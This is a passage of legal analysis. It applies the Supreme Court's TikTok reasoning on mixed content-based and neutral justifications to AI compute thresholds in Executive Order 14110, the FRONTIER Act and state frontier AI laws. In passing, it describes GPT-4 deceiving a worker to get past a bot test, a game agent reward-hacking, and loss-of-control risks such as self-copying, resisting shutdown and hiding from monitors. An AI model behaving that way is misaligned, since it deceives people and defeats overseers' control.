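In August 2020 President Trump banned certain transactions with ByteDance, and about a week later he ordered it to sell the property it used to run TikTok in the United States. Courts blocked the ban because it exceeded the president's statutory powers. ByteDance challenged the order to sell, and the case was paused while the company negotiated with the Biden administration. ByteDance offered to let the American technology company Oracle inspect TikTok's source code, and to let the government shut the platform down in some circumstances. Officials rejected its final proposal,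 from August 2022, because some data would still have gone to China and they didn't trust ByteDance to keep its word.

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024. Starting January 19, 2025, the law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. A sale counted only if it ended any data-sharing agreement with ByteDance and all cooperation with it on "a content recommendation algorithm."

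Those two conditions match the government's two reasons for the law. The government wanted to stop China from collecting data on Americans, which could be useful for blackmail or recruiting spies. It also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on the app.

### The manipulation reason in the D.C. Circuit

TikTok, ByteDance and several groups of users challenged the law in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court the statute allowed to hear such a case. That court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected their challenge in December 2024.

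Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, easily classified the data reason as content-neutral but found the manipulation reason harder to classify. The government feared that China would promote videos that suited its interests, and the government's brief named Taiwan's relationship with China as a likely subject. Ginsburg concluded that this reason referred to the content of TikTok's speech.

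He didn't think that settled the matter, however. The phrase in *City of Austin* is "impermissible purpose or justification", and he saw nothing impermissible about preventing a hostile government from secretly shaping public debate. After a sale, the new owners could show the same videos, and Americans could still watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked. A state could cite this passage to support a narrow reading of *City of Austin*.

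But Ginsburg stopped short of holding that. He wrote that no Supreme Court case had directly addressed the question, which he considered close. He assumed strict scrutiny applied because he thought the law would survive it anyway. In his view, each reason was compelling by itself, and nothing less than a sale would work nearly as well. TikTok had pointed to comments by members of Congress who seemed hostile to some of its content, but Ginsburg set the comments aside, citing *O'Brien*.

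He explained in a footnote why he didn't review the data reason separately under the easier test. Nobody had identified a part of the law that rested on it alone, so he applied strict scrutiny to the whole law. Under this approach, one doubtful reason can raise the standard of review for an entire statute.

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed that the law was valid but would have applied only intermediate scrutiny, partly because of the history of similar regulation. Congress has restricted foreign control of radio since 1912, and regulators had recently refused or revoked permission for Chinese-controlled companies to operate communication lines in the United States. In *City of Austin*, the Supreme Court had treated a long tradition of regulation as a reason not to apply strict scrutiny.

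Srinivasan accepted that the manipulation reason was "self-evidently connected to speech", since it concerned how American viewers might react. But he said that Congress didn't care which topics or opinions China promoted. He suggested that China might even want to spread anti-Chinese videos to create an excuse for acting against the United States. He then considered the manipulation reason together with the data reason and the history, and decided that it didn't call for strict scrutiny clearly enough to outweigh them.

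This reasoning is less helpful for a compute threshold. A legislature worried about pathogen instructions does care which topics a model discusses, and large training runs have no regulatory history comparable to radio's.

### The Supreme Court relies on data alone

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on December 18, heard argument on January 10, and ruled without dissent on January 17, two days before the law took effect.

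The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, even though the law regulated who could control TikTok and imposed no duties on its users. It accepted that an effective ban would burden users' speech.

The Court then found the law's text neutral. The law covered TikTok because of Chinese control, and TikTok couldn't escape it by showing different videos. The company pointed to an exemption for apps that mainly host reviews of products, businesses or travel, which looks like a distinction based on subject matter. The Court didn't decide whether it was, because the exemption applied only to companies that the president might designate later, while the law covered TikTok by name. That reasoning might not help a state that exempted, say, medical models from its compute threshold, because a developer could argue that the exemption was part of the same rule that covered it.

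The data-collection justification was "decidedly content agnostic", so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. The government didn't have to prove that China had already taken Americans' data from TikTok. Congress needed only to have drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

The Court then turned to the manipulation reason. TikTok argued that this reason subjected the whole law to strict scrutiny because Congress wouldn't have passed the law without it. The Court replied that TikTok had cited no precedent on how to review an Act of Congress with both content-based and content-neutral justifications, and it declined to choose a standard. It assumed for the sake of argument that the manipulation reason was content-based, but concluded that, contrary to TikTok's claim, Congress would have passed the same provisions because of the data problem alone.

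The Court relied on a House committee report that was overwhelmingly about data, including how much TikTok collected and how China could force companies to hand it over. The report also described five years of government efforts to deal with the problem. The Court also relied on the fact that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk. It was "especially wary of parsing Congress's motives" because the votes were so lopsided, 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

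The challengers' best textual evidence that the law targeted content was its ban on cooperating with ByteDance over the recommendation algorithm, which seemed to be about what people watched. The government explained that ByteDance trained the algorithm on users' data and had refused to stop sending Americans' data to China for that purpose. The Court accepted this, so the concern about data could explain even this ban.

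Some of this evidence is weaker than the Court suggested. If nobody disputed the risk to data, that shows legislators thought it was real, not that they would have threatened to ban a popular app because of it. The 79 Senate votes were for a large spending package that included the TikTok law, so they are poor evidence of what senators thought about TikTok. Srinivasan also noted that, in the D.C. Circuit, the government didn't argue that the data reason could sustain the law by itself.

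### Two concurrences and a narrow ruling

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the whole opinion except the part that assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. She relied on *Minneapolis Star* and on video creators' right to associate with their preferred publisher. Justice Neil Gorsuch was therefore the only justice who didn't join the opinion's discussion of mixed justifications.

Gorsuch agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral. He was glad that the Court hadn't endorsed the manipulation reason, because journalists and publishers also make choices that their audiences can't see, and what some people call "covert content manipulation" others call "editorial discretion". He also worried that arguments about levels of scrutiny can obscure the real question. Whatever the right level was, he considered protecting Americans' data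 a compelling interest and thought years of negotiation had shown that milder measures wouldn't work. If a court found a state's law content-based, the state could cite Gorsuch and try to satisfy strict scrutiny with its neutral reason.

The Court kept its ruling narrow, partly because the technology was new and the Court had little time to decide. It upheld the law only as applied to these challengers and didn't consider the classified evidence the government filed. According to Schutzen's *TikTok on the Clock*, TikTok avoided a full ban through a restructuring deal announced in early 2026.

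### A test for mixed justifications

Although the Court declined to set a standard, its reasoning can be written as a test with three steps:

1. Sort the reasons for the challenged provision into neutral and content-based ones. If it isn't clear where a reason belongs, assume that it is content-based.
2. Set the content-based reasons aside. Ask whether the record supports the conclusion that the legislature would have enacted the same provision for the neutral reasons alone.
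3. If it does, apply intermediate scrutiny and count only the neutral reasons in the law's favor. If it doesn't, apply strict scrutiny.

The last sentence is an inference. TikTok asked for strict scrutiny on that ground, and *Reed* supports the inference, but the Court did not have to decide what would happen if the government lost at the second step.

The Court also didn't say who has to prove what the legislature would have done. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had refused to rehire a teacher partly because of something he told a radio station. The Court required the board to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. In *TikTok* it said only that the record "adequately supports" the government's answer, which sounds like an easier standard to meet.

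Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety plan for any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The legislature's first reason is that such models might explain how to build weapons. Its second is that autonomous systems based on them might escape human control, for example by copying themselves to other computers and resisting shutdown.

Under *Reed*, the weapons reason probably refers to content, while the loss-of-control reason mostly doesn't, because a program can copy itself without anyone reading its output. The judge would set the weapons reason aside and ask whether the legislature would have imposed the same duty at the same threshold because of loss of control alone.

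The state would have a good case if most of the committee report was about loss of control, or if an earlier version of the bill had cited only that danger and nearly passed. Its case would be weak if the earlier version had died in committee and the bill had passed only after a hearing on pathogens. The case would also depend on what the duty requires, because a general safety plan makes sense for either danger, but loss of control would be a weak reason to require testing whether a model can explain how to grow a virus.

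A close vote would make the second step awkward. If the state senate passed the bill by 21 votes to 19 and one supporter cared only about weapons, the vote without the weapons reason might have been a 20–20 tie. A court is unlikely to examine each senator's motives, which would involve the sort of guesswork that Warren rejected in *O'Brien*. But the state couldn't cite a large bipartisan majority as a reason not to examine them.

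If the state persuaded a court that its law was content-neutral, it would have to defend the law without citing the pandemic, because the Supreme Court considered only the data reason when it applied intermediate scrutiny. The state would need substantial evidence that loss of control is a real danger and that it becomes more likely above the threshold. It might also get less deference than Congress did. The TikTok law concerned a foreign adversary, and *The Exception That Persists* (2025) explains the judges' deference as part of the special treatment of foreign affairs. A state regulating American developers would have a much weaker claim to that treatment.

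Other judges' approaches could give a different result on the same facts. Under O'Connor's opinion in *Turner*, strict scrutiny would apply if the weapons reason appeared in the enacted findings, whatever the other findings said. Ginsburg would probably assume strict scrutiny unless the state could identify a provision that rested only on loss of control. Srinivasan would weigh the reasons together, and he might well apply strict scrutiny because of the fear of a particular kind of information.

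### Critics and later cases

A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2025) gives the most detailed criticism, calling the Court's reasoning a "doctrinal loophole". It argues that if courts ignore a content-based motive whenever a neutral purpose would have been enough, officials can suppress speech they dislike as long as they have another good reason. Its example is a future administration that shuts down 4chan, an anonymous message board, officially because of illegal activity there but also because of its users' opinions.

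The comment argues that precedent required strict scrutiny once a content-based reason was present. It cites O'Connor's opinion in *Turner* and says all the Justices there seemed to agree with her on this point. That probably overstates their agreement, because the majority looked for Congress's "overriding objective" and didn't say what it would do about a lesser one.

The comment also relies on *Eichman*, in which the Court struck down the flag law even though it recognized a neutral interest in the flag as an emblem of national sovereignty. But the Justices thought that burning a flag did not threaten that interest. The interest alone would have given Congress no reason to pass the law, so the *TikTok* test would give the same result.

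Religious freedom cases are a third source. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), the Court struck down a city's rules on animal sacrifice because their real object was to suppress Santeria worship. A city concerned only with cruelty or public health would have written different rules, since these exempted nearly every other way of killing an animal. The case is also consistent with the *TikTok* test.

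The comment is more persuasive about the facts of *TikTok*. It notes that some commentators doubt that data collection was an important motive for the law. It also quotes former congressman Mike Gallagher, who said that the bill "had legs again" after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and suggests that some supporters may have wanted to suppress pro-Palestinian videos. If so, the data reason may have saved the law in court even though it couldn't have gotten the law through Congress on its own. Legislators can also prepare for the test by filling a committee report with neutral reasons, as one would expect from Kagan's warning about invented motives.

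Others object to how little the Court decided. Sharp (2026) places the ruling in a long line of cases where courts deferred to the government on national security, and argues that the Justices missed a chance to create a modern framework for digital speech. Techdirt's *In Upholding The TikTok Ban, SCOTUS Compromises* (2025) warns that a government might get away with an unconstitutional law just by rushing to enforce it before courts can review it properly.

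Goldman, in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*, criticizes the Court for doubting that the First Amendment applied at all. If control of a company isn't a speech issue, he asks, what would stop a legislature from forcing a publisher's owners to sell unless they censored everything favorable to one political party? The test for mixed justifications wouldn't save that law, because its text would refer to content. The hypothetical is still a good reason not to treat ownership rules as unrelated to speech.

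Later courts seem to have said little about what a legislature would have done for its neutral reason alone. In the Eleventh Circuit's *NetChoice v. Uthmeier* (2025), two technology trade associations challenged a Florida law that limits minors' accounts on social media platforms with features such as autoplay and live-streaming. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank supporting the challenge, argued that strict scrutiny applied and that *TikTok* was irrelevant.

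The majority let Florida enforce the law while the case continued. It found the law probably neutral because the text wasn't content-based and the law lacked "a content-discriminatory purpose", according to PYMNTS. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, mainly because adults would also have to verify their ages. Because the majority saw no content-based purpose, it didn't need a test for mixed justifications. A court reviewing a compute threshold would need one if the legislature had enacted findings about both weapons instructions and loss of control.

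## Executive Order 14110 and its two compute thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a mixed justification much like the one in *TikTok*. Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It set two compute thresholds, $10^{26}$ operations for models in general and $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, apparently before any court had ruled on either threshold. The order still matters because later bills in Congress use the higher number, and because Biden explained in some detail what that number stood for.

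### What companies had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defense. He told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. A company had to describe its training runs, say who held the model's weights, and explain how it protected both the training and the weights. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, but it didn't need permission to train or release a model.

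The Commerce Department was supposed to decide which models these duties covered. Until it did, they applied to any model above either cutoff. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general cutoff in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

The order also used $10^{26}$ in a part about foreigners who rent American cloud computers to train models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce was to determine which models those were. Until it did, a model counted if its developer used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train it on a cluster of the size just described.

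### The dual-use definition

The reporting duties were meant for "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at them. It could qualify even if its safeguards made it refuse every question about nerve gas. The definition gave three examples of dangerous tasks, which depend to different degrees on what a user learns from the model.

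The weapons example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for people without expertise who want to design, make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Non-experts mostly lack knowledge, so the obvious way for a model to lower the barrier is to explain things, which would be communicative harm. But an agent could also do much of the work itself without teaching the user anything.

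The order's cyber example was offensive operations "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The word "automated" helps the government because a user can carry out the attack without learning how it works, as with the DVD program in *Corley*.

The last example was a model evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The user learns nothing useful in this case, but deception works only if the model's overseers believe the lie, so a developer could call it a communicative harm. That argument seems weak, because the people deceived would often be the developer's own staff, and it is hard to see whose freedom of speech is at stake in the lie. Obfuscation, such as hiding activity from monitoring software, doesn't need a human audience.

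So only the weapons example depends mainly on what a user learns. That may be enough for a developer relying on *Reed*'s second step, because the definition shows what the number was a proxy for. A company above $10^{26}$ couldn't avoid reporting by proving that its model performed poorly at chemistry. The definition was also an operative part of the order, which makes it better evidence than a speech or a press release. Chief Justice Warren's worry in *O'Brien* about guessing why scores of legislators voted for a bill applies less here, since a president signs an executive order alone.

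Content also appeared in the duties themselves. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

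The question about biological weapons largely concerns what a model can explain, and a developer could have challenged it without proving anything about why Biden chose $10^{26}$.

### The Commerce Department's reasons

Commerce first collected this information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have to give notice of any training run above $10^{26}$ operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, and the answers would be confidential. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

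Most of the bureau's reasons were neutral. Manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and the government wanted to know whether American companies were producing enough suitable models. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable, since a failure in military equipment could kill people, and whether they could withstand cyberattacks. The last reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use models "to develop weapons and other dangerous technologies".

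Under the test drawn from *TikTok*, the question is whether the government would have imposed the same duties without the part of that last reason that refers to content. It probably would have imposed most of them. The bureau surveys other industries that matter to defense, and any careful military customer would ask about training plans and cybersecurity.

The question about biological weapons is harder to explain this way, because an aircraft manufacturer has little reason to care whether its software could help an amateur make one. The bureau said the test results would show whether the country needed to invest in defenses against such dangers. That is a defense reason, but it still depends partly on what a model can tell people. A judge who considered each duty separately might apply intermediate scrutiny to most of them and strict scrutiny to this one.

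There is also some reason to be skeptical of the bureau's emphasis on military supply. The Defense Production Act doesn't authorize general AI safety regulation, so officials who relied on it had to describe their concerns in terms of the defense industry. But Biden's order had already given a supply reason in the sentence that created the reporting duties, which were meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

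### The biological cutoff

Biological sequence data consists of long strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn patterns in these strings much as a language model learns patterns in text, and some models can propose new sequences. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens of sequence data takes roughly $10^{23}$ operations. Such specialized models may be capable in biology even when their training compute is far below a general cutoff, which is the obvious reason for giving them a lower one.

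The biological cutoff fit poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on biological sequences isn't clearly trained on "broad data" and may not be useful in many contexts, so its developer could have argued that the definition didn't cover it. Commerce could have replied that the interim cutoffs applied to "any model".

More seriously, this cutoff was arguably content-based on its face. Suppose two companies each trained a model with $10^{24}$ operations, one on genomes and the other on novels. Only the one using genomes would have had to report. If that is a distinction between subjects of speech, strict scrutiny applies under *Reed* whatever the government's motives were.

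The government's best answer is that sequence data may not be speech, since nobody wrote a virus's genome to express an idea. The order's definitions describe nucleic acids as biomolecules, which are physical things, but a file of sequences is information about those molecules. In *Sorrell*, Justice Kennedy saw a strong argument that even pharmacy records are speech, though he didn't have to decide the question.

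The government could also argue, correctly, that the cutoff depended on what went into training a model rather than on what the model produced, but a judge might not give this much weight. If a state imposed special duties on magazines whose writers mainly read medical journals, it would clearly be targeting medical magazines.

The government may have a stronger argument about the output of a sequence model. A laboratory can feed a proposed DNA sequence into a synthesis machine, which will make the molecule whether or not anyone understands what it does. Such a sequence is closer to the program in *Corley* than to a recipe, although turning a molecule into a weapon would still take considerable human skill. The biological cutoff may therefore have had a more neutral reason than the general one, even though its text is more suspicious. Under *Reed*, a neutral reason wouldn't save the cutoff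 unless the court first decided that the text drew no distinction based on speech.

The government could also point out that companies only had to report. They didn't have to stop training a model or withhold it from the public, and a confidential report doesn't change what anyone can read. But the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and a content-based distinction isn't neutral just because the burden is light. A light burden mainly makes the law easier to defend under whichever test applies.

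The defense supply reason supports the cutoff for biological models less well than the general one. The bureau gave examples such as tanks and radar and left biological models to "a separate survey", so it never explained in its proposal how reports on those models would help the defense industry.

A developer of a general model might argue that the general cutoff, like the biological one, was aimed at biological danger. The two cutoffs were in the same sentence and triggered the same duties. The drafters set the limit a thousand times lower for biology, so they presumably had biological danger in mind when they chose the numbers, and they may have expected general models to become dangerous in the same way at $10^{26}$. The government could respond that biological risk had its own cutoff, so the general one must have been about something else. It could cite the cloud computing rules, which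 used $10^{26}$ as a sign of cyber capabilities, to suggest that the general cutoff was about those capabilities too.

The government's reading is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the definition behind both cutoffs lists weapons first. The biological cutoff probably adds little to what the definition already shows. A developer of general models also might not be able to challenge that cutoff's text directly, just as TikTok couldn't rely on the exemption for review apps.

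### Federal thresholds after the revocation

Commerce had not finalized its rule by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

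A few days before Trump took office, Commerce had issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, which it identified largely by training compute. A license requirement restricts distribution, so it is a heavier burden than a reporting requirement, at least if weights are speech. In May 2025 Commerce told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Formal repeal has been slower. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew a final rule that was meant to rescind parts of it.

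Trump's own order on advanced models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models based on their capabilities rather than compute. The director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" by their scores on classified tests of cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

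A voluntary program is much harder to challenge under the First Amendment, but it isn't clear how voluntary this one is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The White House finalized the program's framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). As long as the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they measure a model's ability to break into a network or to explain how to do it.

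Bills in Congress have reused the $10^{26}$ threshold. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy a model above the threshold without complying with it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The dangers the bill lists include loss of control and the erosion of civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

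In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House with four colleagues. Developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish a report on each new model, and the larger of these developers would also need a safety framework and yearly audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

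The bill defines catastrophic risk using much the same three dangers as Biden's order. A model might help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evade control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the sponsors tied the threshold to these dangers more closely than Biden did. A Commerce official could raise it, and would have to set it at the level that best captured the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk. A developer could quote that instruction to show the threshold's purpose.

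The sponsors also limited the weapons danger to "assistance that is not publicly available" and excluded information that people can already find elsewhere. This leaves out a model that only repeats a textbook, and it would help the government argue that the law is narrowly tailored. But it would make content neutrality harder to defend, because an official applying the definition would have to compare what a model tells its users with what they could have read elsewhere.

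## The California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois all apply their frontier AI laws to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and the FRONTIER Act's later definition is similar. The states' legislative records differ much more. A California Assembly committee wrote several pages about pathogens and runaway models, New York's findings are mostly about transparency, and Illinois enacted no findings.

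### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with $10^{26}$ operations and costing more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Penalties would have started at up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the next bill.

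SB 1047 was meant to prevent harms such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Because the bill would have banned some model releases outright, a First Amendment challenge to it would have been more serious than a challenge to any of the laws that followed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly to its use of model size as a measure of danger. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

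In court, a developer could quote the first of those two complaints to argue that a compute threshold fits its purpose badly, and that size isn't the "special characteristic" O'Connor looked for in *Minneapolis Star*. A state could quote the second in its defense, because a law that treats a recipe assistant and a virology assistant alike applies regardless of what they output.

The Assembly committee reprinted most of Newsom's veto message in its analysis of SB 53, so legislators had his criticism in front of them when they chose $10^{26}$ again. On its own, the message would be poor evidence of why a later legislature passed a different bill, because a veto message explains why a bill failed.

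### One threshold and two sets of duties

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

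All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. A large developer's report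 on each model must also summarize its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The differences are mostly in deadlines and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
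| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Registration and a share of the program's costs | No | Large developers | Large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws has the most suspicious feature of Biden's order, a lower cutoff for models trained on biological data. But they cover only foundation models, which they define as trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A weather model trained with $10^{27}$ operations would probably fall outside that definition, which makes it harder for a state to argue that its threshold is a general rule about computing that happens to reach some speakers.

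The revenue test is harder to defend as a measure of danger. If two companies train identical models, but one earned $490 million last year and the other earned $510 million, only the second has to publish a safety framework. The Assembly committee explained that the stricter duties fall on "better-resourced" developers. Minnesota made a similar argument about large newspapers, which Justice O'Connor doubted. Three business groups told the committee that the bill should focus on the risk from a model, not the size of its developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with powerful models. California's best answer is that the revenue test only adds duties, since a small company above the compute threshold still has to report incidents.

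The New York and Illinois laws go further and more closely resemble the laws in the newspaper cases. Later sections of New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's running costs. Illinois has nearly the same rule. Like Minnesota's tax, the charge falls only on a few large companies, and a company has to pay it before operating a model. But the money pays for supervising those same companies, whereas Minnesota wanted general revenue that it could have raised from anyone. The disclosure statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not what a model can say.

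These laws can also regulate content indirectly, through a developer's own framework. A large developer has to follow its framework, and a state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The laws don't require a model to refuse questions about nerve gas, but if a developer promises in its framework that its model will refuse them and the model answers anyway, the attorney general could sue over those answers. The state would argue that it was only enforcing the company's own promise. That is a good argument if the company was free to promise something else, but a company that has to describe how it reduces the risk of weapons assistance has few alternatives.

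### California's reasons for SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group for advice on frontier models. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and SB 53 carries out some of its recommendations.

In the passages that the Assembly committee quotes, the working group mostly argues for transparency. It compares AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew about the dangers of their product before the public did. It advises legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already create. It warns that no single threshold suits every purpose and recommends that the state be able to replace its metrics, not just update the numbers. It also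 cautions against ordinary measures of company size, but the legislature kept a revenue test.

The rest of SB 53's record contains reasons of all four kinds that matter for a compute threshold.

**Public transparency.** Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave the committee a statement that discusses published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster but doesn't mention weapons. An interest in learning what companies have found out about their own products doesn't depend on what a model tells its users. However, requiring developers to publish this information compels them to speak, which raises a separate First Amendment problem.

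The committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialized training asked chatbots about pandemics. Within an hour, the students had identified four candidate pathogens, and the chatbots had explained how to synthesize them and find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. This harm is clearly communicative, because the committee was concerned that such answers would help untrained people "understand methods" and warned of lower barriers to "sensitive biotechnological knowledge".

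The committee wrote that AI can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, which lets attackers operate on a larger scale with less skill. It cited power grids as a possible target.

The analysis discusses loss of control at greater length than any other danger. One example is a game-playing system that kept scoring points by driving a burning boat in circles without finishing the race. Another is GPT-4, which tried to hire a person to get past a test meant to block bots, and claimed to be visually impaired when the person asked whether it was a bot. The committee conceded that experts disagree considerably about the extent of this risk.

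The analysis also raises a concern that would hurt California's defense of the law more than the concern about pathogens. The committee worried that persuasive chatbots could spread propaganda and leave many people "highly susceptible to the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". This worry is about people being talked into opinions, so it is much closer to the disagreement half of *Reed*'s second step than a fear of laboratory instructions is. It helps the state that the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover propaganda. A judge would probably treat the passage as background from a general survey of AI, much as Kennedy discounted Congress's praise for local news in *Turner*.

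The state might have more trouble with another sentence in the analysis, where the committee says that each of the three dangers in the bill is a capability that once "required expert-level knowledge". A developer could argue that California saw even cyberattacks and loss of control as problems of knowledge. The state could answer that replacing an expert is different from teaching someone to be one, and cite the lines that follow, where the committee explains that a model can write malicious code, find weaknesses and act with little or no human prompting.

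The committee treated compute as a proxy for catastrophic risk, but wrote that it might not remain the best one and that the compute needed for a model "capable of catastrophic harm may decrease". (It also called FLOP "operations per second", although the bill correctly counts operations.) Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model. These could include criteria based on capabilities. A developer can therefore argue that the threshold stands for catastrophic risk, and that the definition of catastrophic risk lists help with weapons first.

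Under the test drawn from *TikTok*, California would still have a fairly good case, because autonomous attacks, loss of control and transparency would together have been enough reason for the same threshold and most of the same duties. The state could also cite the votes of 37–0 in the Senate and 10–0 in the committee, but both came before the September amendments that settled the bill's final scope. A committee analysis is also weaker evidence than enacted findings, and much weaker than the law's own definitions.

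### "Expert-level assistance" and information that is already public

Those definitions are where a developer would probably start. The text of SB 53, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

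- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

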